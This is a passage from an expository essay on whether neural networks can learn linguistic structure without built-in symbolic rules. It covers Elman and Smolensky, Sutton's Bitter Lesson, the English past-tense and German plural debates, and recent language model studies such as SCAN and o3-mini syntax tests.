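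The program that generated the sentences also had categories such as "human noun" built into it. Elman's network therefore recovered categories that were already in the data. A learner should do that, but a small artificial language makes it unusually easy. The network also had no way to connect its groups of words to actual people and plates, which is Harnad's grounding problem. McClelland joked that the task was like learning a language by listening to the radio.

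The following year, Elman trained a network on sentences with clauses inside them, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". After "chases", the next verb has to be plural to agree with "boys", although the nearest noun, "Mary", is singular. The network correctly predicted a plural verb. Elman found that its hidden activity differed slightly depending on whether the sentence began with "boy" or "boys". The difference lasted through the inner clause and disappeared after the main verb, when it was no longer useful for predicting the verb.

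The representations in Elman's network became unreliable after about three levels of clauses, especially when one clause interrupted another. People have similar trouble with such sentences, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had attributed to limited memory rather than limited rules. Elman's network has no separate set of unlimited rules, because the same units handle both memory and grammar. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, found that a network of this type can learn to recognise permitted sequences perfectly when the grammar is simpler and has a fixed number of states.

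Elman's network failed when he gave it complex sentences from the start, so he trained it on simple ones first. A nativist could object that he supplied some of the structure by choosing that order. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later reported that similar networks could learn without starting on simple sentences.

Elman compared his network to a combination lock. The numbers in the combination open the lock, but they are not parts of the open lock. Words likewise move the network from one state to another without remaining inside it as pieces. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a thought to contain its parts much more literally. If Elman is right, a system can respond correctly to a sentence's structure without meeting that requirement.

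### Telling "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John"

Smolensky instead designed a representation by hand and proved what it could do. As in Marcus's illustration, he multiplied a pattern for John by a pattern for the role of agent to get a grid that binds the two. His 1990 paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how a network can hold several such bindings in the same units and still recover each one.

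Suppose a network represents John as (1, 1, 0) and Mary as (0, 1, 1). Adding these patterns gives (1, 2, 1) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John, so the network also needs patterns for the roles. The agent, who loves, could be (1, 1), and the patient, who is loved, could be (1, −1).

For "John loves Mary", multiplying John by the agent pattern gives a grid with the rows (1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying Mary by the patient pattern gives (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, −1). The network adds the two grids. Exchanging John and Mary gives a different total:

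| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

To find out who does the loving, multiply each row by the agent pattern, add the results and divide by 2. For "John loves Mary":

- Row 1: (1 + 1) / 2 = 1
- Row 2: (2 + 0) / 2 = 1
- Row 3: (1 − 1) / 2 = 0

The answer is (1, 1, 0), which is John. The same steps applied to the other sentence give (0, 1, 1), which is Mary.

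Smolensky proved that exact recovery is always possible if no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the other roles' patterns, though the network may have to multiply by a pattern other than the role's own. If the patient's pattern were (1, 0), multiplying by the agent's pattern would return John plus half of Mary, while multiplying by (0, 1) would return John alone. A network with more roles than role units cannot meet the condition, so its answers start to blend.

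This answers the charge that patterns of activity cannot represent who did what to whom, but it does not show that a network would learn to represent sentences this way. Smolensky wrote that the learning rules and simulators of the time did not seem powerful enough for that. He also rejected the idea that networks should merely run symbolic programs, because he thought the programs would remain just as brittle. He hoped symbols would turn out to be an approximate description of something more flexible.

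### The Bitter Lesson

By the 2010s, networks were large enough to do practical work, and the argument spread from psychology to engineering. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods that depend on human knowledge.

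His explanation is that researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same. That is nearly true during a single project, when adding expert knowledge may be the best way to improve a program. But if computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years. A program that searches or learns can use the increase to get better results, while a program with a fixed list of rules only produces the same answers faster.

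In chess, one of Sutton's examples, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and he recalls their dismay when deep search defeated Kasparov. He draws the same lesson from Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He also objects to building in ways of thinking about space, objects or agents, which Spelke believes infants start with. He argues that the contents of minds are too complex for that, and that engineers should build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

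Sutton argues against specifying in advance what a mind should know, but he still expects engineers to design the methods of search and learning, so he does not think raw speed is enough.

That same month, Brooks replied that AI systems still relied on human ingenuity. Image-recognition networks, for example, usually apply the same weights across the whole picture, so they do not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Engineers designed them that way because moving an object does not change what it is. Deep Blue scored chess positions using thousands of features that its designers had chosen. AlphaZero learned without human games, but its designers gave it the rules and a method for searching ahead. Marcus had already cited this in 2018 as an example of built-in structure.

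Transformers are a more important case. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe them as implementing a form of memory addressing, a central part of symbolic computing that lets a system look up stored information by its location. An engineer who uses a transformer has therefore built in something that symbol systems need.

The critics are right that Sutton's winning methods contain designed structure, but it is mostly not the kind that Pinker or Spelke had in mind. A transformer's design makes some things easier to learn, but it contains no list of nouns, theory of objects or cheater detector, and the data determine most of what the network learns.

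### Computing speed and training computation

The history of hardware does not settle whether raw operations are enough for intelligence. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005 and was not intelligent, but it was running physical simulations for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and nobody had a program that might have made it intelligent.

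A brain's speed also leaves out how long it has been learning. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, then over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, it performs:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. That is twenty times the brain's total.

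Operations per second is a rate, like a car's speed, while total operations are like the distance travelled. A single processor running at 10^14 operations per second would need more than 6,000 years to perform 2 × 10^25 operations, while 25,000 of them working together would take about three months. Running a trained model takes far fewer operations per second than training it. A model with 100 billion weights can produce ten word pieces per second at 2 × 10^12 operations per second, a fiftieth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

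Moravec and Kurzweil were therefore asking when a computer could run a mind at a reasonable speed. For a system that learns, the cost of training it may matter more. But the comparison with a human lifetime depends heavily on the estimate for the brain:

| Brain's operations per second | Total in 10^9 seconds | GPT-4's training compared with that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 10^23 | 200 times as much |
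| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 times as much |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 10^25 | Twice as much |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | One fiftieth as much |

The last row allows for Rose's objection that the usual estimates are far too low. The comparison treats a multiplication in a chip as equal to a signal between nerve cells, and it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. It doesn't show how much training a machine needs. A large total isn't enough either, because a computer could perform 2 × 10^25 operations forecasting the weather without learning any language.

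### What learning would have to produce

To answer the critics, defenders of learning have to show that a general method produces the structure the critics said was missing, using available data. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, that structure is representations that keep track of who did what to whom in any combination, and for Marcus it is rules that extend to values outside the training space. Fluent answers do not prove that a network has either, because it might produce them from memorised examples.

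"Available" also means different things to an engineer and a psychologist. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while developers train large language models on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Models trained on human-sized amounts of text are much less impressive. People wrote most of the text in the larger training sets, so it already reflects whatever structure their minds have. An engineer can use all of it without caring where that structure came from, but a psychologist who wants to explain how children learn has to get similar results from what a child sees and hears.

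## Rules or associations: the English past tense

Psychologists have used the English past tense for their most thorough tests of the claim that learning can supply structure. It combines a simple rule with fewer than 200 exceptions, and children make revealing mistakes with it. Rumelhart and McClelland argued in 1986 that a network could learn both the regular and the irregular forms without containing any rule. Two years later, Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long attack on that network.

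Participants in the debate have often conflated two questions, whether a network can learn to form past tenses correctly and whether it learns to do so as people do. A network could form them correctly without learning as people do, just as a pocket calculator multiplies correctly without working the way a schoolchild does.

### One rule and its exceptions

The regular ending is nearly always "-ed" in writing, but speakers pronounce it in three ways, depending on the last sound of the verb:

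| Last sound of the verb | Sound of the ending | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| t or d | "id" | patted, padded |
| Any other voiceless consonant, such as k or p | "t" | sacked |
| Any other voiced consonant, or a vowel | "d" | sagged, showed |

The rule of adding "-ed" covers most English verbs. In *How do we get there?*, Ma and Gao (2022) counted 3,857 regular verbs in a database of 4,039. The other 182 have an irregular past tense, though 32 of them also have a regular one. For example, the past tense of "knit" can be "knit" or "knitted".

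Irregular verbs are few but common, and many belong to families, such as "sing/sang" and "ring/rang", or "cling/clung" and "fling/flung". People sometimes extend these families to new words. Adults often accept "splang" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling", so they must know more than a list of exceptions.

In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko found a simple way to study such knowledge. She showed children a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. Then she showed them two and waited for them to finish the sentence "There are two…". Children who said "wugs" could not have been repeating a word they had heard. Berko also used invented verbs. Researchers now call any test of this kind a wug test.

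### Rumelhart and McClelland's network

Verbs differ in length, but a simple network has a fixed number of input units. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore represented each word as a set of three-sound sequences, with # marking the edges of the word. For example, "cat" becomes #ca, cat and at#. They then replaced the sounds with broader features, such as "vowel" or "voiceless", so that similar words would activate many of the same units. This gave them 460 input units for the verb and 460 output units for its past tense.

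Each of the 460 input units was connected directly to each of the 460 output units, giving 211,600 weights, with no hidden units in between. An output unit was likely to switch on if its total input exceeded a threshold, and its weights changed only when it gave the wrong answer.

The output was another set of triples, which had to be matched to a word. The researchers chose a few likely candidates by hand, such as "broke" and "braked" for "break", and took the one closest to the output (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018, *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*). They did not claim that people do anything similar.

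The network attracted attention because it seemed to reproduce a pattern in children's speech. Young children often say "came" correctly, later start saying "comed" as well, and eventually return to using only "came". Plotted over time, their accuracy forms a U shape. The obvious explanation is that they memorise "came", then discover the "-ed" rule and apply it too widely.

Rumelhart and McClelland got a U-shaped curve without a rule. They first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. Then they added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular. Training on so many regular verbs strengthened the connections to the "-ed" units from nearly all the input units, including the ones that "come" switches on, so for a while the network tended to produce "comed". Further training gradually corrected this error by adjusting the weights from the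 particular combination of features in "come".

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince showed that sets of triples are a poor way to represent words. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *algal*, "straight", and *algalgal*, "ramrod straight". Both contain the same triples: #al, alg, lga, gal and al#. A network that uses this encoding cannot tell them apart, however long it trains. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, though they contain the same four sounds. Neighbouring sounds often change places as a language develops (English "bird" was once "brid"), which would be odd if the two versions had nothing in common.

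The network also made too many mistakes. Pinker and Prince estimated that it favoured the correct form for only about 67% of verbs. It made some errors that children hardly ever make, such as "pang" for "pinged". It also blended regular and irregular forms, as in "ated" for "ate", and produced stranger errors, such as "membled" for "mailed".

The network produced the blends because each output unit switched on or off independently of the others. The units for a changed vowel could therefore come on together with the units for "-ed", and nothing in the network checked that the result was a plausible word.

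Pinker and Prince argued that the U-shaped curve came from the training schedule. The network's errors appeared when the researchers suddenly added many regular verbs to its training. Children experience no such change, because the proportion of regular to irregular verbs in adults' speech to them stays about the same while they are learning. This is a serious objection to the network as a model of children, though it doesn't show that a network can't learn the past tense.

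Other objections concerned what the network left out:

- It received only the sound of a verb, so it had to treat "write" and "right" alike, although their past tenses are "wrote" and "righted".
- It learned only past tenses, although the same sound pattern appears elsewhere. The "s" in "sacks", for example, becomes a "z" sound in "sags".
- It could just as easily have learned to reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", which no human language does.

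Pinker and Prince thought many of these problems came from the central ideas of connectionism and would recur in any network without symbols. But the triples, the single layer of weights and the training schedule were choices that another researcher could change. The objection about reversed words applies more widely, but a system of symbolic rules could reverse a word just as easily, so its designer would also have to rule that out.

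### Words and rules

Pinker's alternative, which he explained for general readers in *Words and Rules* (1999), has two mechanisms. Memory stores irregular past tenses and links similar ones, which is why "spling" can suggest "splang". A rule adds "-ed" to any verb unless memory supplies an irregular form. Pinker therefore accepted that something like a network might handle the irregular verbs, but not the regular ones.

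The theory explains "comed" as a lapse of memory. A child who knows the rule but fails to retrieve "came" in time will add "-ed". The theory also explains why the regular ending works with verbs that resemble no others, such as Marcus's "outgorbachev". Similarly, baseball commentators say a batter "flied out", not "flew out", because the verb comes from the noun "fly ball" and so has no link in memory to "flew". A network that receives only sounds could not distinguish this verb from the ordinary "fly", though one that also received information about meaning might.

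In 1992 Marcus, Pinker and colleagues published a study of 11,521 irregular past tenses from recordings of 83 children. The median child wrongly used the regular ending in 2.5% of cases. A child who had replaced memory with a rule would make the mistake far more often, so the low rate fits occasional lapses of memory. The psychologist Michael Maratsos objected that a few very common verbs dominate such figures, and that children make the error much more often with verbs they seldom use. Pinker's theory can explain this, since rare words are harder to remember. A network could also produce this pattern, because a verb that seldom occurs in training has little effect on the weights.

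Some people with brain damage have more trouble with regular verbs and others with irregular ones, which seemed to suggest that the two depend on separate systems. Kirov and Cotterell note that later work cast doubt on these results. Even if the results are correct, they do not show whether one of the systems contains a symbolic rule.

### Networks that get the past tense right

Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell repeated the test with a type of network engineers had developed for translation. It reads a verb one sound at a time, then produces the past tense one sound at a time, drawing on whichever parts of the verb are relevant, so nobody has to supply candidate answers. It also keeps the sounds in order, so it represents *algal* and *algalgal* differently.

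They used a database of 4,039 verbs, of which it marked 168 as irregular, and kept back a tenth of the verbs for the final test. For comparison, they trained a program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules:

| | Network | Rule-learning program |
|---|---|---|
| Regular verbs in the training set | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| New regular verbs | 98.9% | 100% |
| Irregular verbs in the training set | 97.6% | 0% |
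| New irregular verbs | 28.6% | 0% |

The low score for new irregular verbs is not a fault, because nobody could guess "went" from "go", and people usually treat unfamiliar verbs as regular. The network did the same, and all its errors on irregular verbs were regular forms like "throwed". Most of the irregular verbs it got right had a close relative in the training set, such as "draw" for "withdraw". It produced no blends like "ated", though a few of its errors on regular verbs were odd, such as "thun" for "thinned".

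Kirov and Cotterell also trained one network on four forms of each verb, including the "-s" and "-ing" forms, with a label indicating which to produce. It learned the past tense faster than a network trained only on the past tense. This answers the objection that a network could not use what different endings have in common.

The result shows that a network can learn the pattern. It doesn't show that learning needs no built-in structure, because engineers designed the network to process sequences. But they built in nothing about verbs, endings or which sounds are voiced. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, later examined a network of this kind and found that its internal patterns for sounds formed three groups, which matched the three pronunciations of "-ed" almost perfectly.

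Ma and Gao got similar results with transformers. Different versions correctly formed the past tense of at least 93% of new regular verbs, but only 0–22% of new irregular ones. Over a third of the errors on regular verbs came from miscopying the verb itself, as when a transformer left the "l" out of "unleash". A copying mechanism, which can transfer a sound directly from input to output, generally helped. This slightly supports Marcus's view that networks benefit from a built-in copying operation.

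Ma and Gao also varied the training data to find out what makes an ending the default. In one set, they repeated each irregular verb as often as it occurs in ordinary English but included each regular verb only once, so 92% of the examples were irregular. The transformers still got at least 93% of new regular verbs right. When each pass through the data contained 48 regular verbs and 129 irregular ones, their accuracy fell to between 52% and 61%. So the number of different verbs that take an ending matters more than how often each verb occurs. People seem to generalise on the same basis.

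### Comparing networks with people on invented verbs

A network's correct answers on real verbs are weak evidence that it resembles a person, because a real verb usually has only one correct past tense. Invented verbs are more informative. Albright and Hayes had asked people for the past tense of 58 invented verbs, such as "rife", which might become "rifed", "rofe" or "riff", and recorded how many people gave each form.

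Researchers can then test whether a network ranks the verbs in the same order as people. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Kirov and Cotterell reported correlations of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, both higher than the rule-learning program's.

But those figures came from one trained network. Corkery and colleagues trained the same design 20 times, with different random starting weights and two slightly different lists of verbs. All the networks were almost perfect on the verbs they were trained on, but their correlations with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones, so Kirov and Cotterell had apparently been lucky with their starting weights.

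People differ from one another too, so Corkery and colleagues also treated 50 networks as 50 people and pooled their answers. The correlation between the networks' answers and people's was then 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. The networks used irregular forms too often. For "chind", both people and the networks favoured an irregular past tense, but people chose "chind" and the networks chose "chound".

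Less training made the networks more like people on invented verbs. After ten passes through the data, the average correlations were 0.47 and 0.50, but the networks could produce the past tense of only 6.5% of real irregular verbs. Adults who give "splang" as the past tense of an invented verb also know real forms like "sang", so these networks are not good models of adults either.

The rule-learning program fitted people's answers best on six of the eight measures that Corkery and colleagues compared. Instead of the single rule for regular verbs that Pinker proposed, the program learns many rules, some very narrow, and gives each a confidence score based on how well it has worked. For example, it might learn that "ee" becomes a short "e" between "l" or "r" and "d", as in "lead" and "breed". It also scores "-ed" higher for some kinds of verb than for others, and people's answers vary in much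 the same way. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that one rule applies equally to every regular verb. In Kirov and Cotterell's test, however, the program never gave an irregular form as its first choice, even for verbs in its training set.

Ma and Gao's transformers were even less consistent. For regular forms, their correlations with people's answers ranged from −0.19 to 0.70, depending on the design and the training data. They also relied on regular forms more than people did. For all but one of the 58 invented verbs, at least some people produced an irregular form, but one of the two transformers that matched people best gave only regular forms for 36 of them.

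This rigidity may come partly from the training, which adjusts a network's weights to put all the probability on one correct answer and does nothing to preserve reasonable alternatives. But children also mostly hear one past tense for each verb, and they still grow up to give varied answers.

### The German plural

It is hard to tell from English whether people use a rule, because the regular ending is also by far the most common. A network that merely extends the most common pattern will look as if it uses a rule. In 1995, Marcus, Pinker and three colleagues therefore studied German, which has five main plural endings (counting no ending as one), no single one of which covers a majority of nouns.

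They argued that the regular, or default, plural ending in German is "-s", although only about 4% of nouns take it. Germans use it for surnames, abbreviations and many words borrowed from other languages, where the other endings don't seem to fit. If a rare ending can be the default, then an ending can't become the default just by being common. They predicted that networks would wrongly extend a more common ending.

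To test speakers, they invented 24 nouns. Half rhymed with real German words, and half, such as "Fnöhk", sounded unlike any. People rated "-s" highest for 7 of the 12 unusual nouns but only 2 of the 12 rhyming ones. However, some test sentences used the nouns as family names, which always take "-s" in German, and this may have made the ending seem more acceptable throughout. A later study with 585 participants found much less use of "-s".

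McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, gave the same nouns to 150 German speakers and to 25 networks of the kind that Kirov and Cotterell had used. They presented all the nouns as neuter, because gender affects the choice of plural. The results show how often each group chose each ending:

| Ending | Share of all German nouns | Speakers, rhyming nouns | Speakers, unusual nouns | Networks, rhyming nouns | Networks, unusual nouns |
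|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | 48% | 25% | 35% | 6% | 3% |
| -e | 27% | 45% | 45% | 68% | 92% |
| None | 17% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| -er | 4% | 17% | 7% | 22% | 3% |
| -s | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

The speakers used "-s" slightly more often for unusual nouns, but 6% is very little for a default. They used "-(e)n" far more often, and its share also rose for unusual nouns. So the experiment gives little support to the idea that "-s" is the only regular plural.

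The networks nevertheless failed in the way Marcus and his colleagues had predicted. In the training data, "-e" was the most common ending for neuter nouns and for one-syllable nouns, and the networks gave it to nearly every unusual noun. Only 3% of the neuter nouns in those data take "-(e)n", yet speakers used it about ten times that often. People must rely on something besides how often each ending occurs among similar nouns, and these networks did not learn it.

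The networks still formed the correct plural for 89% of real nouns that were not in the training set. Speakers are also less consistent about "Fnöhk" than the table suggests. McCurdy and colleagues found that people produced "-e" most often but gave "-(e)n" the highest ratings. In about a third of cases, speakers preferred a different plural from the one they had just produced.

### Invented words in language models

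Large language models learn word endings as a by-product of predicting text, and on simple tests they now do about as well as people. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. BERT, which its designers built to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text, failed almost completely and gave answers such as "tree". Taken together, the other five models, which included GPT-4 and DeepSeek, did not differ significantly from people overall. They did better than people in English, where people scored 85%.

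However, the test was easy. The researchers made most of the nouns by changing the first consonant of a real word, as in "mucumber" and "rospital", so a model could find the plural by copying the end of "cucumbers" or "hospitals". The scoring also understated how well people did, because it counted "sungi" as a wrong plural of "sungus", though anyone who knows "fungi" might reasonably say it.

Pantelidou and colleagues found that the models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is. The models did worst in Catalan, which resembles Spanish in complexity but has far fewer speakers and presumably much less text online. Children learning Catalan have no such disadvantage, because they need only the speech around them. The study covered just four languages, though, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

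Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, looked more closely at how a model handles new words, using nouns formed from adjectives by adding "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness". Those ending in "-ive" or "-ous" may take either. For each of these four endings, they invented 50 adjectives and recorded which of the two possible nouns the language model GPT-J assigned a higher probability.

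They chose GPT-J, a fairly small model from 2021, because its training text is public, so they could train two simpler programs on words from the same text: Albright and Hayes's rule learner, and an analogy program that compares a new adjective with similar stored ones. The two programs matched GPT-J equally well on adjectives ending in "-able" and "-ish", where a rule and an analogy give the same answer. The analogy program matched it better on the less predictable adjectives.

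To turn the invented adjective "pepulative" into a noun, the rule learner chose "-ity", because that is the most reliable ending after "-tive". Among nouns formed from real adjectives ending in "-lative", 88 also end in "-ity" and only 27 in "-ness". But "manipulative" is one of the closest neighbours of "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 times for "manipulativity". GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness". The analogy program did too when it counted every occurrence of a word, but it chose "-ity" when it counted each word once.

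Research on word endings suggests that people generalise mainly from the number of different words. If so, GPT-J gives more weight than people do to how often each word occurs. It also differs from Ma and Gao's transformers, whose accuracy on regular verbs hardly depended on repetition.

Hofmann and colleagues also found that word frequency affected GPT-J's behaviour even with the regular endings. They take this as evidence against the idea that the model handles regular words by rule and the others by analogy. On a strict version of the words-and-rules theory, the mind does not store regular forms at all, so their frequency should make no difference. This argument is weaker than the one from "pepulative", because a language model becomes better at predicting any word it has seen often. The frequency of familiar words might therefore affect GPT-J's answers even if it used a rule for new ones.

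The choice between "a" and "an" looks much more like it follows a rule. Like the choice between the three sounds of "-ed", it depends on a neighbouring sound and applies to any word. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this choice in three small language models. A model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. Kim and Lee looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that would be high for words beginning with a vowel sound and low for all others.

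They set the weights using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", then tested the sum on exceptions such as "hour" and "unique". It classified at least 95% of the exceptions correctly in every model. The sum therefore reflects sound and not just spelling, even though the models had learned from text alone.

Next they gave the models invented words, which were random lists of numbers similar to those for real words, and changed only this sum. The models favoured "a" when the sum was low and tended towards "an" when it was high. The models could not have memorised which article goes with a word that did not exist. They thus apply one condition to any word, regardless of its other properties, which is much of what Pinker and Marcus wanted from a rule. Kim and Lee caution that this describes how the models behave and does not show that they contain a symbolic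 rule.

The models still differ from people here. An English speaker who says "an hour" can also hear that "hour" begins with a vowel sound. But when Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether an invented noun began with a vowel sound, changing the sum had only a weak and inconsistent effect on their answers.

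## Whether networks apply rules beyond their training examples

Kim and Lee's invented words were similar to real ones, so choosing between "a" and "an" kept the models close to what they had learned. Marcus has predicted since 1998 that neural networks generalise well in such cases, which fall within the range of their training examples, and fail outside that range. Researchers can test this prediction on behaviour alone, but the range of the training examples, which had an exact meaning for the small networks Marcus tested in 1998, has no exact meaning for a language model.

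### Identity rules with shared weights and random codes

Marcus's copying network failed on odd numbers. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, showed that sharing weights between digit positions fixes this failure. They trained networks on the sixteen even numbers with five binary digits and tested them on the sixteen odd ones. An ordinary network correctly copied an average of 12% of the odd numbers over 100 runs, while a network with shared weights copied all of them.

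Sharing weights builds in the assumption that a digit means the same thing in every position, but people make that assumption too. If each position had its own arbitrary symbols, so that "!h*7@" turned into "8j?:y", people would also struggle to guess what an unseen symbol becomes.

In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) represented each item as a list of random numbers spread over all the input units, whereas Marcus had given each digit or word its own unit. If "ga" is (0.3, −0.2, 0.4), every input unit is active whenever "ga" appears, so training adjusts every weight. A new syllable such as "wo", represented as (−0.1, 0.4, 0.2), then passes through weights that training has already set. In some experiments, the lists came from pre-training on a separate task, which gave similar items similar lists.

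The networks were tested only on items that had not appeared in training. They could still tell pairs of identical items from pairs of different ones, and could continue ABA sequences after seeing only correct examples. A network trained on single pairs could also judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, as AA and BB do.

So a network can learn identity without the built-in operation on variables that Marcus thought it needed. Geiger and colleagues agreed with him about encodings that give each item or property its own unit, and supported his claim mathematically. The new lists came from the same range of random numbers as the old ones, so Marcus could reply that the test never left the training range. But his prediction is much weaker if a change of encoding can bring almost anything into that range. Bees are also a difficulty for him, because they can learn to match identical items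 and apply this to new ones. Anyone who treats the ability as proof of symbols has to conclude that bees have symbols.

### Combining familiar words and endings

Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for something broader than identity, the ability to use any known word in any suitable combination. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni published a test of this called SCAN. It contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, for example, and "walk left and run" becomes LTURN WALK RUN. They trained networks of the kind then used for translation and varied which commands they kept for the test:

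| Commands kept for the test | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of them | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Every combination containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination containing "jump" | 1.2% |

For the "jump" test, the networks learned that "jump" on its own means JUMP, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and thousands of other combinations. Someone who had learned the words of Evans's toy language separately would understand "jump twice" at once. "Turn left" was easier because the networks had also been trained on left turns in many other commands, such as "walk left".

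The networks did worse than Marcus had predicted. They failed on "jump twice" even though both "jump" and "twice" occurred in training, which puts the phrase inside the training space as he defined it in 1998.

Lake and Baroni themselves published a way round the problem in *Nature* in 2023. They trained an ordinary transformer on about 100,000 small invented languages. In each, the network saw a few examples, such as "dax" paired with a red circle and "lug fep" paired with three blue ones, and then had to interpret a new phrase such as "dax fep". Because the words changed meaning from one language to the next, the network could not improve by memorising them, only by getting better at working out meanings from the examples. This is called meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn.

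On new languages of this sort, 25 people gave the expected answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. Lake and Baroni had also trained the network to reproduce typical human mistakes. When they applied the method to SCAN, the network's error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1%, but it still failed completely on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in its training examples.

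A defender of Marcus can say that the network still generalizes only within its training range, which now consists of whole languages rather than single examples. It handles new words because it has practised on thousands of languages with new words, and it fails on new lengths because it never practised on them. That seems right, but the network's success with new words also shows that practice can supply the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed to a symbol system. Children also get plenty of practice with new words. The main doubt is whether their practice resembles a series of languages that researchers designed for training.

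Having a model write out its reasoning also changes the results. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a language model 14 worked examples showing how to split a SCAN command into shorter ones and solve those first. The model then got at least 99% of commands right, including the longer ones, compared with 16% when the examples showed reasoning without the splitting. However, the examples gave the model the method for splitting commands, and SCAN had been public for four years, so the model may have seen it in training.

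Turkish and Finnish are a harder test of the same ability, because their speakers build long words by adding several endings in a fixed order. Turkish *kişi*, "person", can become *kişiliklerin*, "of the personalities". In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues gave models a root and its endings in scrambled order and asked for the word. They also replaced real roots with invented ones, for instance telling the model that *nisi* means the same as *kişi*.

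GPT-4 did best of the models, but in Turkish it scored 43 percentage points below native speakers on real roots and 51 below on invented ones. The gaps in Finnish were similar. GPT-4's accuracy in Turkish fell almost to zero for words with the most endings, while people did about as well on long words as on short ones. When the endings were given in the right order, so that the models only had to join them, their scores rose by up to 20 points. The models could evidently follow the instructions but often could not put the endings in order.

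Ismayilzada and colleagues compared the models with only two speakers of each language, but the gaps are too large for the small sample to matter much. The age of the models matters more, because all of them date from 2024 or earlier and developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering.

### OpenAI's o3-mini on sentence structure

One such reasoning model did poorly on English syntax. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, including Marcus (2025), gave 26 prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. In one prompt, "glart" is both a kind of alien and a verb meaning "to please". "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is then a grammatical sentence, meaning that aliens whom aliens please also please aliens. The model also accepted two ungrammatical versions, one with a single extra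 "glarts" at the end and one with three.

Given a list of sixteen sentences, the model rejected all eleven ungrammatical ones but also three of the five grammatical ones. It also had trouble writing a deliberately ungrammatical sentence, offering "Who did who see?", which English speakers can use to ask about two people at once.

Some of these failures are weak evidence that a system lacks grammatical structure. The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense, and "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which is missing a verb. Psycholinguists study sentences like these because people tend to accept them too. One of the supposedly grammatical sentences, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", makes sense only if Saul is something that can be won. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human participants for comparison.

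They ran the prompts three more times with similar results, so the errors were not flukes. But 26 prompts is a small sample, and o3-mini was the smaller version of o3. They submitted the article three months after OpenAI released the full version in April 2025, but did not report results for that version or any newer model. Their conclusion that more computing power alone will not readily solve the problem therefore goes well beyond the evidence. To support it, they would have to compare models trained with different amounts of computation.

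### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known recent test of Marcus's prediction is *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made gradually longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

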